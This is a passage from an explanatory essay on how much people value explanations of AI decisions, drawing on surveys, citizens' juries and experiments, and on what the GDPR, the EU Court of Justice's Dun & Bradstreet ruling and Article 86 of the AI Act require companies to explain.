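Most surveys find that people value explanations but don't always put them first. In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies with about 2,500 participants. People preferred explainable AI systems, and considered explanation more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between explanation and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations. Rudin recommends almost the reverse, although she would reject the choice they were given.

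How much people value explanation also depends on the kind of decision. In a British study from 2021, two citizens' juries with 18 members each spent several days questioning experts about four uses of AI. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, the jurors preferred accuracy to explanation. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. Thirty-six people can't represent a country, but they had far more time to think than survey respondents. Their answers are consistent with the idea that patients mainly want to recover, while applicants and defendants may want to contest the result.

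Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found in three of their experiments that participants demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The researchers attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide, the British Psychological Society reported in 2022. If so, part of the public demand for explanation rests on the mistake that Zerilli and colleagues describe. That doesn't make the demand unjustified, since correcting the mistake could equally lead people to ask more of judges and recruiters.

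### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Where such decisions are allowed, the person affected has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed about what this phrase required. The regulation's preamble, which is not binding, mentions a right to an explanation of the individual decision. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes similar legislation outside the EU, such as New York City's law on automated hiring.

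In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies must explain about automated decisions, in a case about the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

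The Court therefore ruled out one of the four senses, the list of calculations. It requires the company to say which inputs mattered and to outline how they led to the decision. A justification that merely sounds reasonable would not be enough, because the company has to give the principles it actually applied. For a credit score, the lender can often meet the requirement by running the model again with a different income or debt. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommended this approach in place of importance scores.

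Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation relies on a high-risk system, for example in recruitment or lending, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The affected person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is closest to a justification together with the inputs that mattered, and the organisation does not have to describe the steps inside the network.

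Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems in these fields to 2 December 2027. The right covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it may have little practical effect before then.

Neither right applies when a person decides without such a system, so European law requires more of machines than of people. But its requirements are close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Under US lending law, a lender must give the main reasons for refusing credit whether an employee or a model made the decision.
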